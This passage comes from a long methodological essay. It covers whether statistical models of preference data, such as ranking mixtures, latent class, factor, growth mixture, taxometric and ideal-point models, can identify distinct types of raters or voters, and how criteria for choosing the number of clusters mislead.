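In the original theorem, $m is the total number of alternatives, and every person ranks all of them. *MoPLEx* describes $m$ as the length of a ranking. The two definitions agree when every ranking covers the same $m$ responses, but they differ when each person ranks only a few responses from a larger pool.

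Two types and three alternatives are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that every type is indifferent between B and C, so that types differ only in how often they put A first. Using the formula in Zhao and colleagues' proof, one can construct these two solutions:

| | One type | The other type |
|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 20% of people, A first 20% of the time | 80% of people, A first 60% of the time |
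| Solution 2 | 70% of people, A first 40% of the time | 30% of people, A first 80% of the time |

Both solutions produce the same full distribution of rankings. A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 19%, and B and C are equally likely to take either of the remaining places. Someone indifferent among all three would put A first 33% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a fifth of people in the first solution dislike A, while both types in the second like it. A report based on the first solution would describe a dissenting minority that doesn't exist in the second.

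The proof generalises this construction. When all alternatives except A are tied, only A's position matters, so each type reduces to a list of $m$ probabilities. If $m$ is smaller than $2K$, the lists for $2K$ different types can't be linearly independent, so some weighted combination of them equals zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures with the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that each side has exactly $K$ types. The shorter proof in *MoPLEx* omits that step, although the original theorem covers it.

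*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons if there are at least five items, although the bound seems to rule out finding even two types from pairs if $m$ is the length of a ranking. Each comparison can come from a different person. Four items are enough if people choose among three at a time or give full Plackett–Luce rankings.

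Pairs require at least five items because with fewer, there are more unknowns than pairs. Each type has one score per item, but only differences between scores matter, so two types with five items have $2\times4=8$ free scores. The size of the first type is a ninth unknown, and five items form 10 pairs. With four items, there are 7 unknowns and only 6 pairs. Having enough pairs does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turned the problem into a system of polynomial equations. They used computer algebra to check one numerical case, in which the only solutions were the true one and its relabelled copy. They then used a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all parameter values.

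The 2022 theorem allows exceptions of measure zero, so it is compatible with the earlier counterexamples. Two types are exact opposites only if every score in one is the negative of the corresponding score in the other, and almost any small change to the scores breaks that pattern. The theorem also applies only to mixtures of two types. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) gives a counterexample with three equally common types, in which the observations cannot determine the types even when each observation is the noise-free score difference between two items. In September 2026, the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, by Fang, Han and colleagues, still described mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

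For full rankings, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identifiability for at least six alternatives and up to

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

types. With ten alternatives, the limit is 24 types, even though strict identifiability already fails with six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the negative results to incomplete rankings, where the limit depends on which parts of the rankings people provide.

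These limits matter for a well-known study of Irish voters, which fitted four types to rankings of five alternatives and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues note that strict identifiability fails in this case and that their generic theorem doesn't cover it, so another set of blocs might fit the rankings exactly as well. Zhao and colleagues don't show that such a set exists, but they ask for a justification for treating the blocs as unique.

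Generic identifiability can also help little in a finite sample when the true model lies near an exception. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested an algorithm on simulated comparisons and found that it recovered the true components in most settings. The algorithm failed when many components had highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated. The first situation is plausible for human groups, since people with different moral outlooks often agree on most questions.

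### Three classes and four yes-or-no questions

Latent class models have an advantage over models of isolated comparisons: they use several answers from each person. Allman and colleagues base their results on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal about three observed variables. For each variable $j$, let $I_j$ be the largest number such that any $I_j$ classes have linearly independent answer distributions. A model with K classes is then identifiable up to relabelling if

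$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2K+2$$

Surveys usually have more than three questions, so Allman and colleagues sort the questions into three bundles and treat each bundle as one variable. For example, two yes-or-no questions become a variable with four possible answers. For almost all parameter values, $I_j$ is the smaller of K and the number of possible answers to the bundle.

With two classes, three yes-or-no questions are enough, since $2+2+2=6$. With three classes, the sum must reach 8. Five questions, in bundles of two, two and one, reach it with $3+3+2=8$, but four questions, in bundles of two, one and one, give only $3+2+2=7$.

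The statistician Leo Goodman showed that answers to four yes-or-no questions cannot determine a model with three classes. The model falls short of Kruskal's condition, although that alone doesn't prove that a model fails. It has 14 parameters, made up of 12 answer probabilities and 2 class sizes, but the distributions it can produce form a space of only 13 dimensions. A typical one of these distributions therefore comes from infinitely many different sets of classes, and an analyst could move continuously from one set to another without changing the fit. Comparing the number of parameters with the amount of data would not reveal this problem. Four questions have 16 possible sets of answers, whose proportions must sum to one, which leaves 15 free proportions, more than the 14 parameters.

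The missing dimension comes from the structure of the model. Crossing the four possible joint answers to two of the questions with the four joint answers to the other two gives a four-by-four table. With only three classes, its determinant must be zero. The questions can be divided into pairs in three ways, which gives three such equations. Two of them are independent, and they reduce the 15 dimensions to 13.

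The table of twelve invented raters in the first section also has four yes-or-no questions. Two classes are generically identifiable from such a table, but three are not. If an analyst set K to three and split the permissive raters in two, the answer probabilities of the resulting classes would be partly arbitrary, even with a million raters. A fifth question would remove this particular problem.

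Some latent class models also use information such as age to predict class membership or answers. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) combines Goodman's approach with Kruskal's theorem to give conditions under which those models are identifiable.

### Four sushi groups from 45 proportions

Some methods claim to find groups in much less information. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, started with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They kept only the proportion who preferred each kind to each other kind, which is 45 numbers, and discarded every link between one person's answers. From these proportions they recovered four groups:

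| Share | Top choices | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40.7% | fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll | sea urchin |
| 30.9% | fatty tuna, sea urchin, egg | cucumber roll |
| 17.7% | sea urchin, cucumber roll, tuna | fatty tuna |
| 10.7% | salmon roe, shrimp, sea eel | squid |

This is possible because the method assigns each group one strict ranking. Everyone in a group counts as preferring the higher-ranked item in every pair, so each of the 45 proportions should equal the total size of the groups that rank one item above the other. Four groups allow only 16 such sums. If 71.6% of people preferred one kind of sushi to another, for example, they would be the members of the first two groups. Under this assumption, aggregate proportions contain a lot of information about who agrees with whom.

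In the four-group solution, 82.3% of people prefer fatty tuna to egg, and the other 17.7% form the group that ranks fatty tuna last. A single Bradley–Terry population with a score gap of about 1.5 would produce almost the same proportion, because each person would sometimes choose egg. A method that allows no randomness within groups has to create a separate group to account for those choices. Aledo and colleagues describe the third group as a "compensatory counterweight" to the main trend.

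If 5,000 people chose by tossing coins, every proportion would be close to 50%. The method could fit these proportions almost perfectly with two equal groups that have exactly opposite rankings. Any ranking and its reverse would fit equally well, which gives more than 1.8 million possible pairs of groups. Going from one group to two would reduce the error from its maximum to almost zero, which would look like strong evidence for two groups.

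Small errors could also change the sushi solution. The first group makes up 40.7% of people, and the second and fourth together make up 41.6%. Explaining a proportion by the first group instead of the other two therefore changes it by only 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the fit's average error of 2.7 points. Aledo and colleagues chose four groups because improvements seemed to level off after that, but a fifth group would have removed 39% of the remaining error, not much less than the 44% that the fourth removed.

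Their simulations support the method when its assumptions hold. They created groups with very different central rankings and limited how far individuals could depart from their group's ranking. With the correct number of groups and little noise, the method usually recovered the group sizes. But with more noise, the best solution it found for four equal groups had sizes of 38%, 25%, 25% and 11%. When they allowed four groups in a population with two, the method split both true groups.

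The 5,000 individual sushi rankings still exist and could provide a better test. If the four groups are real, many people's rankings should lie close to one of the four orders, and few should lie between them. Aledo and colleagues report no such comparison. Their groups are therefore one compact description of 45 proportions, and the proportions alone give little reason to believe that 17.7% of the participants dislike fatty tuna.

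### Types assumed from the start

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the population consists of K types. Allman and colleagues assume that K is known and say that they do not consider how to find it. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types. Their results establish that if K types produced the answers, no other set of K types would have produced the same ones, apart from rare exceptions, but the results are not evidence that types produced the answers.

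The theorem by Fox and colleagues differs in covering smooth distributions of taste as well as separate types. Exact choice probabilities could therefore distinguish the two in principle, but only if the choice model is correct and the features vary as the theorem requires.

A latent class model does not offer this choice between types and a continuum. In the previous section, a two-class model divided a population with a single smooth peak into two classes with high confidence. The 20 comparisons per person in that example are more than enough to make two classes generically identifiable. With a large enough sample, analysts working separately would find nearly the same two classes, but their agreement would be no evidence that the population contained two types.

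## Distinct types or slices of a continuum

An obvious alternative to distinct types is that raters differ by degree, and an analyst can fit a model of this kind to the same data. A *factor model* explains why answers go together by placing each rater on one or more continuous scales, called factors, rather than in a class as a latent class model does. Choosing between the two models by how well they fit is difficult because the correlations between answers, the most familiar summary of the data, can be exactly the same under both.

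### The same correlations from types and from a scale

Take two classes with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. Members of one class say yes to question $i$ with probability $a_i$, members of the other with probability $b_i$, and the difference is $\delta_i=a_i-b_i$. Because of local independence, the share of all raters who say yes to both $i$ and $j$ is $\pi a_ia_j+(1-\pi)b_ib_j$. Subtracting the product of the two overall yes rates gives the covariance:

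$$\pi a_ia_j+(1-\pi)b_ib_j-\bigl(\pi a_i+(1-\pi)b_i\bigr)\bigl(\pi a_j+(1-\pi)b_j\bigr)=\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

Now suppose that there are no classes. Each rater has a position $f$ on a single scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and says yes to question $i$ with probability $\mu_i+\lambda_if$. The number $\lambda_i$, the *loading*, measures how strongly the question depends on the scale. The covariance of two answers is then $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. This is also a product of one number per question, so setting

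$$\lambda_i=\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\;\delta_i$$

makes every covariance identical in the two populations.

With two equally large classes, one saying yes 75% of the time and the other 25%, the classes differ by 0.5 on every question. The covariance of any two answers is $0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5=0.0625$, and each loading is 0.25. A population whose members have personal yes probabilities spread evenly from about 7% to 93% has the same covariances. In both cases, any two answers have a correlation of 0.25. Adding more raters or questions would not make the correlations differ between the two cases.

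K−1 factors can reproduce the covariances that K classes produce. These covariances depend on how far each class's average answers lie from the overall average. Weighted by class size, the K deviations add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and at most K−1 independent directions remain. If the classes line up as low, medium and high on every question, a single factor is enough. Five real types could therefore appear in a factor analysis as four "dimensions of opinion", and a researcher could not detect the mistake from the correlations.

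The models can match in principle, but fitted models don't always do so. *On the Relation Between the Linear Factor Model and the Latent Profile Model* (2011) finds that two bell-shaped classes underestimate the covariances, though not the variances, when one bell-shaped factor produced the data. A simple calculation suggests why. If an analyst cuts a normal distribution at its mean, the difference between the two halves accounts for only 64% of the variance. The rest lies within the halves, and it can't explain correlations between answers because local independence assumes that answers are uncorrelated within a class. Three slices, cut at the best places, account for 81%, four for 88% and five for 92%. Each extra class therefore improves the fit a little, even though the population contains no distinct types.

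### Looking beyond pairs of answers

Correlations use the answers two at a time, and longer sets of answers contain more information. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, suppose each rater answers four questions. If there are two types, 21.1% of raters say yes exactly twice, compared with 23.0% if the probabilities are spread evenly along a continuum. An analyst would need roughly 2,500 raters for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Two types are much easier to tell from a continuum with 20 questions, because only 1.0% of raters say yes exactly ten times if there are two types, compared with 5.5% if there is a continuum. It is a sign of types when few raters say yes about half the time, as was the case among the twelve invented raters.

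In 2006, Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale tested whether model comparison could use this kind of information. They simulated data from populations with classes, with factors and with both, and fitted models of each kind. Fitting only latent class models to data from a continuum tended to produce too many classes, and fitting only factor models to data from a mixed population tended to produce too many factors. Comparing the whole range of models usually identified the right kind, though success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people were in each.

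This result helps researchers who fit both class models and continuous scales. At a minimum, a report must compare the two to test whether groups are distinct types; comparing two classes with three and four is not enough. Researchers who study political ideology have debated this comparison for voters. But Lubke and Neale's simulations included the model that generated the data among the candidates, an advantage that real studies lack. When every candidate has the wrong form, a model with extra classes can fit best because those classes compensate for the error.

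### Classes made from one skewed population

The best-known demonstration comes from *growth mixture models*, which sort people by how they change over time, for example by how their drinking changes between ages 15 and 30. The members of each class vary around an average trajectory, usually following a normal distribution. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed in 2003 that such a model can favour several classes even when the data come from a single population, if the measurements are skewed. A single normal curve is symmetric, so it cannot fit a long right tail, but two overlapping curves can, with a small one covering the tail. The analyst then finds a large "typical" class and a small "high" class.

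A later simulation shows how often this happens. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, used Bauer and Curran's growth model to generate 6,000 data sets, each from one group measured on five occasions. They varied the number of people and the skew, and fitted one class and two classes to every data set. The table gives the share in which the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing the number of classes, pointed to two classes:

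| People | No skew | Slight skew | Stronger skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

Larger samples eliminated the error when the data were symmetric, but eventually made it certain when the data were skewed. The skew is a real feature of the population, so a larger sample provides stronger evidence against a single normal curve, and the only available alternative was two normal curves. Guerra-Peña and colleagues chose levels of skew that are common in social science and would not worry most analysts.

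They then replaced the normal curve with the skew-*t* distribution, which has adjustable skew and tails. BIC then selected one class in every condition, but other tests still gave false alarms in up to 11% of data sets with 200 people. A more serious limitation is that the simulation contained no real second class, so it cannot show whether the skew-*t* model would have found one. The model might have fitted a small but real group as the long tail of a single class.

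On real data, the number of classes depended on the assumed shape of the curve. Guerra-Peña and colleagues analysed the reading scores of 3,856 American children from kindergarten to the end of first grade. By BIC, the best model had five classes with normal curves, four with the flexible skew-*t* curves, and six with either of two intermediate shapes. Nobody knows which shape is right, so the number of "kinds of reader" remains uncertain.

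The classes a model finds can depend on the scale of measurement. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* fitted a growth mixture model to body mass index, which is skewed, and then to its logarithm. The largest class had nearly the same trajectory both times, although its share fell from 88% to 75%. The other classes changed, and the logarithmic model separated people who had previously shared a class. Taking logarithms keeps everyone in the same order, so a class that appears or disappears as a result is poor evidence of a separate kind of person. The same concern applies to ratings of AI responses, because the distance between 4 and 5 on a rating scale has no natural size.

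### Groups as approximations

Bengt Muthén, who developed much of the software for these models, replied to Bauer and Curran in the same year. He accepted that a skewed single population and a mixture can be hard to separate statistically, and argued that analysts should also ask whether the classes make substantive sense. In his example, which used mathematics achievement in grades 7 to 10, membership in a class with poor development predicted later dropping out of high school. Predicting an outcome outside the model makes a class more useful, but a slice from the bottom of a continuum would also predict dropping out, since low achievers drop out more often whether or not they are a separate kind. Muthén's check therefore supports the difference claim more than the types claim. To support the types claim, analysts would have to show that the outcome changes abruptly at the class boundary,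 not just that its average differs between classes.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin and the psychologist Richard Tremblay defended groups on other grounds, as an approximation, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Nagin's trajectory model gives everyone in a group the same underlying curve, with only random variation around it. In *Developmental Trajectory Groups* (2005), Nagin and Tremblay list three misconceptions about the model: that individuals actually belong to a trajectory group, that the number of groups in a sample is fixed, and that members follow the group's trajectory in lockstep.

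Robert Sampson and John Laub thought this conceded too much. In *Seductions of Method* (2005), they applied the concession to a well-known theory that divides offenders into those who persist through life and those who stop after adolescence. They wrote that if groups are only approximations, the theory explains something that doesn't exist, and there might as well be ten groups as two. They also pointed to earlier papers in which Nagin and Tremblay had recommended the model for questions about distinct types of people, and argued that "a model cannot be said to discover what it assumes".

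Both sides have a point, and this limits how analysts can use preference clusters. The approximation defence is sound, but it gives up the claim that the clusters are distinct types. An analyst who uses it to answer a critic's question about spurious classes cannot then describe the values of "the third community" in the conclusion, as if that cluster were a distinct group.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of dimensions. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) reviews simulations in which three to six classes recovered the average and spread of a continuous population well, with errors of at most 5% in one study and 11% in another. Those populations varied along only one or two dimensions, and the samples had at least 500 people. The number of points needed grows quickly with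 more dimensions. A grid with five points per dimension has 25 points in two dimensions and 125 in three. Sterba and colleagues found that the approximation could be less accurate in their own simulations, which used more dimensions and smaller samples.

They also show why the appearance of the classes is a poor guide to whether they are distinct types. When people vary along one dimension, the classes look like parallel lines, and a careful reader will suspect that they are slices of a single scale. With two dimensions, the lines can cross. With three, some lines rise where others fall, so the classes seem to differ in kind, although the simulated population is as smooth as before. The same can happen with opinions. Suppose people in one cluster want strict refusals and blunt feedback, while people in another want lenient refusals and gentle feedback. Both clusters could come from a continuous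 population in which caution and bluntness vary separately, even though they look like two distinct outlooks.

### Choosing the number of classes

Analysts usually fit a series of models with increasing K and compare them with one or more criteria. The likelihood alone would be useless, because an extra class can never lower the best achievable fit. The Bayesian information criterion therefore adds a penalty for complexity:

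$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+q\log N$$

Here $L$ is the maximised likelihood, $q$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of raters. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value.

The formula explains why large samples produce more classes. In the earlier single-peaked population without types, each rater makes 20 comparisons, so an extra class adds 21 parameters: one probability for each comparison and one class size. Going from two classes to three improves the log-likelihood by about 0.16 per rater. With 100 raters, the first term of BIC falls by about 32 and the penalty rises by 97, so BIC is lower with two classes. With 1,000 raters, the first term falls by about 320 and the penalty rises by only 145, so BIC is lower with three. With 10,000 raters, BIC is typically lowest at four classes. A company that repeated its survey with ten times as many people would find an extra class each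 time, and might well conclude that opinion was fragmenting even though the population had not changed.

The *bootstrap likelihood-ratio test* compares K classes with K+1 by simulation:

1. The analyst fits both models and records how much the extra class improves the fit.
2. The software generates artificial data sets, often a hundred or more, from the fitted model with K classes.
3. It fits both models to each artificial data set and records the improvement again.
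4. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets in which the extra class helped at least as much as it did in the real data.

A small p-value shows that the K-class model, exactly as specified, is unlikely to have produced the data, but not which part of the model is wrong. There may be a real extra class, two questions may overlap in wording, or a class may be skewed. In simulations by Guerra-Peña and colleagues, this test wrongly favoured two normal classes in only 3% of the symmetric data sets at every sample size. With the stronger skew, it did so in 41% of data sets with 800 people and in all of those with 3,200.

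The *Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test* addresses the same question with a formula, which saves a lot of computing, but its results depend on the software. For one set of nine yes-or-no questions, the program Mplus gives a p-value of 0.15 for three classes against two, so the analyst would stop at two. Latent GOLD, also widely used, gives a value below 0.001 for the same comparison. The two programs estimate the uncertainty in the model's parameters differently, and both versions of the test produce false positives too often. In simulated samples of 1,000 people from four well-separated classes, a valid test at the 5% level would wrongly indicate a fifth class in 5% of samples. The Latent GOLD version did so in more than half, and the Mplus version in between 10% and 25%. BIC and the bootstrap test are safer choices, subject to the problems above.

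*Using the Multidimensional AIMES to Estimate Connection-to-Nature in an Australian Population* provides an example of such disagreements. It divided its survey respondents into two subsamples. In one, the Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test supported two classes, while BIC kept falling and the bootstrap test supported every class that the researchers added. They chose two classes for that subsample and three for the other. The final classes alone do not show how many other solutions were available.

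Criteria that produce false classes from a continuum can also miss real ones. One set of simulations used five equally common types, with neighbouring types half a standard deviation apart on every question, which psychologists call a medium difference. With 250 to 1,000 people and 6 to 15 questions, BIC never identified all five types, and the bootstrap test did so at most 8% of the time. None of seven common methods reached the usual target of 80% accuracy for small or medium differences, whether there were three or five types, and adding more people barely improved the results.

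When the types were 0.8 standard deviations apart, whether BIC found all five depended on the amount of data. With 15 questions, it found them in 1% of samples of 250 people, 60% of samples of 500 and all samples of 1,000. At 1.5 standard deviations, BIC was always right. Entropy was unreliable for choosing the number of types at nearly every distance.

The criteria therefore select too few clusters when real types overlap as much as groups of people usually do, and too many when the population is a continuum and the sample is large. A K of four could come from a population with six types or with none, and the analyst cannot determine from the criterion which error is more likely.

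### Letting the model infer the number

Some methods avoid a separate choice of K by estimating it along with everything else. A recent example for rankings is Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*. A *Mallows model* assumes that a cluster has one consensus ranking $\rho$ and that other rankings become less likely the further they are from it:

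$$P(R)\propto\exp\left\{-\frac{\alpha}{n}\,d(R,\rho)\right\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $d$ is a distance between rankings, and a larger $\alpha$ means members stay closer to the consensus.

The algorithm goes through the raters one at a time, many thousands of times. Each time, a rater either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. The rater is more likely to join a cluster the larger it is and the better its consensus fits the rater's ranking. The setting $\psi$ controls how readily new clusters appear. At the end, the software records how often each pair of raters shared a cluster and derives a single partition from those frequencies. Zuccato and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters during the run is often too high, especially when $\psi$ is large, which is one reason for relying on the pair frequencies.

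Tests of the method used simulated groups of 100 raters, divided into clusters of 50, 25 and 25, with preferences over 30 items. Each rater revealed either about eight top choices or about 30 of the 435 possible pairwise comparisons. The method found three clusters in 28 of 30 data sets with top choices and in 26 of 30 with pairwise comparisons. The older approach, which fits models with different numbers of clusters and looks for a bend in a plot, found three clusters in 17 of the top-choice data sets and 10 of the pairwise ones. In a quarter of all cases, the plot had no clear bend.

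Even when the method found the right number of clusters, it could still put some raters in the wrong one. Agreement with the true partition averaged 0.85 for top choices and 0.79 for pairs on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random assignment. These averages exclude the six data sets in which the method found the wrong number of clusters. Fixing the number at three in a conventional mixture model gave almost exactly the same agreement, so the remaining errors came from how little each rater had revealed, not from uncertainty about the number of clusters.

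This is a strong result for a population that has types, and the types here were easy to tell apart. One cluster's consensus was the exact reverse of another's, and the remaining cluster had the top and bottom halves swapped. None of the 60 data sets came from a continuum, so the simulations don't show how often the method would find clusters where none exist.

The film ratings that Zuccato and colleagues analysed next leave that question open. The data covered 206 MovieLens users and 50 popular films, chosen because their ratings were the most informative. The method gave two clusters a probability of about 98%, whereas the plot used in the older approach was consistent with two, six or eight. The value of $\psi$ did not force a division, since it implies a 96% prior probability of a single cluster. This supports the difference claim, because the users do not all share one consensus ranking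 with noise around it. But the 98% compares two clusters only with other numbers of clusters. If taste in films varies gradually from one extreme to another, two consensus rankings will still fit the ratings better than one.

### Testing for types directly

*Taxometric analysis* tests whether groups are distinct types or slices of a continuum, which the criteria for K don't address. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed it to find out whether a condition such as schizophrenia has a sharp boundary. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* contrasts taxometrics, which aims to detect which kind of structure is present, with ordinary models, which estimate the parameters of a structure the analyst has already chosen.

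One of its procedures, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), needs only two measures. The analyst ranks people by their score on one measure, cuts the ranking at some point, and calculates how much higher the average score on the other measure is above the cut than below it. The analyst then moves the cut along the ranking and plots the difference at each point.

Suppose that two equally common types differ by 2 points on the other measure, and that the line-up separates them cleanly. A cut in the middle gives a difference of 2 points. A cut that leaves only the top 5% above it gives about 1.05, because nearly half of the people below it also belong to the high type. The plot therefore peaks in the middle. On a bell-shaped continuum with a correlation of 0.5 between the measures, the middle cut gives a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and the cut at the top 5% gives 1.1. This plot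 dips in the middle, because the people at the extremes are the most unusual. Types and continua can therefore produce identical correlations but curves of opposite shape.

Real curves are noisier, and skew can distort them just as it distorts a mixture model. Analysts now deal with this by simulation. For example, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* built two artificial populations of 100,000 people, one with types and one without, both with the skew and correlations of the real data. It drew 100 samples from each and ran three taxometric procedures. The usual summary is an index between 0 and 1 that measures which set of artificial curves the real curve resembles more. Values near 1 favour types, values near 0 favour a continuum, and analysts commonly treat those between 0.45 and 0.55 as inconclusive. The study found that callousness and lack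 of emotion in these young people were a matter of degree.

Taxometric studies usually find a continuum rather than distinct types. The largest meta-analysis of this research, led by the psychologist Nick Haslam in 2020, covered 317 findings from 183 articles that had used an index of whether the data fit types or a continuum better. Findings of a continuum outnumbered findings of types by five to one, and none of the 17 subject areas supported types overall. Studies with the index were almost five times as likely to find a continuum as studies without it, which suggests that many of the older "types" were artefacts. Haslam and his co-authors named six plausible exceptions, including autism and problem gambling.

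Even the exceptions may partly reflect how researchers assembled their samples. *Categories or dimensions*, a 2026 review of taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders, warns about "artificial admixture", which occurs when researchers recruit patients from clinics and comparison subjects from elsewhere, then merge them. The merged sample contains many people with severe difficulties, many with hardly any and few in between, even if the trait varies smoothly in the population. The review found a marked risk of this bias in the studies that supported autism as a distinct type. Six of the 14 articles also used clustering, and the researchers mostly interpreted the clusters as support for types. But a merged sample can bias both methods in the same way, so their agreement on it adds little evidence. In one study of ADHD the methods disagreed, with taxometrics supporting a continuum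 and clustering suggesting possible subgroups.

Most of this evidence concerns personality and mental disorders, and attitudes to AI might have a different structure. It is still a reason to start by assuming a continuum and to ask for positive evidence of types. Taxometrics can provide some of that evidence for preference data, but it needs measures that separate the supposed types by about 1.25 standard deviations or more. A single yes-or-no answer rarely does this, so an analyst would have to combine several questions into each measure. The standard test compares two types with a continuum, so a report of nine groups would need a separate test for each boundary it describes as real. If a company recruited half its raters from safety researchers and half from enthusiastic users, the panel could pass those tests easily, because the recruitment would have left out people with views in between.

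## What the study of political ideology shows

Political scientists have argued for more than sixty years about what types of voters exist and whether voters' opinions fall on a single scale from liberal to conservative. Much like analysts of preference clusters, they infer what kind of person would support a given set of policies. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, sorted more than 280,000 Americans into three types and concluded that a single scale describes the views of nearly three quarters of them. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique titled *"Moderates"*, found that the same model gives about the same share when the population contains no types.

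### How loosely opinions hang together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse asked how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. He called the strength of these links *constraint*. When constraint is strong, people who want lower taxes nearly always oppose gun control too. According to Broockman and Lauderdale, he concluded that most Americans did not organise their opinions along a single liberal–conservative dimension. A contributor to Boston Review writes that Converse found about 10 to 15 percent of the electorate to think in ideological terms.

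Opinions can also be connected for other reasons. Converse gave the example of attitudes to social groups. People who sympathise with Black Americans may support a set of policies, and people who are hostile to Black Americans may oppose the same policies, whatever either group thinks about taxes. A left–right scale would miss the connection between these opinions.

Many answers also seem to change at random from one survey to the next, a finding that WelcomeStack's *Voters are not fools* traces to Converse. He explained some of this change with an early mixture model. A panel of voters was asked in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Their answers looked as if some voters never changed their opinion and the rest answered by tossing a coin. The model fitted other questions less well.

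Someone who gives liberal answers to half of the questions in a survey could hold moderate views, strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others, or no real views. Counting liberal answers would make all three kinds of people look moderate.

### Positions on a scale

The *ideal point model* gives each person a position on a scale and predicts their answers from it. The probability that person $i$ says yes to question $j$ is

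$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\Lambda\bigl(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)\bigr),\qquad \Lambda(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's ideal point, $\alpha_j$ is the position at which yes and no are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the question divides people. If $\alpha_j$ is 0.5 and $\beta_j$ is 2, a person at 1.5 says yes 88% of the time and a person at −0.5 says yes 12% of the time.

The formula follows from the idea that people prefer the nearer of two outcomes. Suppose that a yes vote leads to a policy at point $a$ and a no vote to one at point $b$, and that a person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal point. The advantage of yes over no is then

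$$(x_i-b)^2-(x_i-a)^2=2(a-b)\left(x_i-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

which has the same form as the expression inside $\Lambda$, with the cutpoint $\alpha_j$ halfway between the two policies.

Reversing the signs of $x_i$, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the answers cannot show which end of the scale is conservative. Analysts use outside information to decide. For example, the code in the critique's *Online Appendix* reverses an estimated axis if it points the opposite way from the respondents' party identification.

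With two dimensions, positions can also be rotated. The model uses the sum $\tilde\alpha_j+\beta_{j1}x_{i1}+\beta_{j2}x_{i2}$, which stays the same if everyone's position and the question weights rotate together. Take a person at (1, 1), whom an analyst might describe as conservative on both economic and social issues. After a rotation of 45 degrees, that person is at (1.41, 0), which looks strongly conservative on one dimension and neutral on the other. The predictions are identical, so the model's fit is no reason to prefer either description.

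Rotation doesn't change the distances between people, so it doesn't change clusters based on those distances. Stretching one axis can change the clusters, even though the model fits the answers equally well if the weights on that axis shrink to match. Suppose four people sit at the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 4 units high. K-means with two clusters separates the top pair from the bottom pair. If the analyst stretches the horizontal axis threefold, k-means separates the left pair from the right pair instead. Software usually fixes the scale by a convention, such as giving every axis the same spread, but other conventions would fit the answers equally well.

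### Three types of respondent

Fowler and colleagues wanted to separate genuine centrists from other people who look moderate. They classified 285,485 respondents, using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans, from 2012 to 2018, plus a 2010 sample of 1,300 people who were asked 133 policy questions. They used only surveys that asked each person at least about 20 policy questions, because in their simulations with ten questions, the estimated share of people in each type was off by up to almost 25 percentage points.

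Their mixture model has three types, each with its own formula for a yes answer:

$$P(y_{ij}=1\mid\text{ideological})=\Lambda\bigl(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)\bigr)$$

$$P(y_{ij}=1\mid\text{idiosyncratic})=\lambda_j$$

$$P(y_{ij}=1\mid\text{inattentive})=\tfrac12$$

Ideological respondents, whom Fowler and colleagues call "Downsian" after the economist Anthony Downs, each have a position on one left–right scale. Idiosyncratic or "Conversian" respondents are supposed to hold real opinions that don't fit the scale. Inattentive respondents answer as if by tossing a coin. The idiosyncratic type is an ordinary latent class with local independence, meaning that its members' answers to different questions are statistically independent, while the ideological type spans a continuum of positions.

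The model uses EM to estimate the three shares and all the question parameters together. To calculate how well the ideological type explains someone's answers, it averages over all positions on the scale instead of picking the one that fits that person best. About 74% of respondents had a membership probability above 0.9 for one of the types, but probabilities this high are also common when there are no types.

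Across all the surveys, 72.8% of respondents were ideological, 20.7% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive. The ideological share ranged from 62% in 2015 to 82% in 2017. The surveys asked different sets of questions, which is a more likely explanation than a fifth of Americans changing type in two years.

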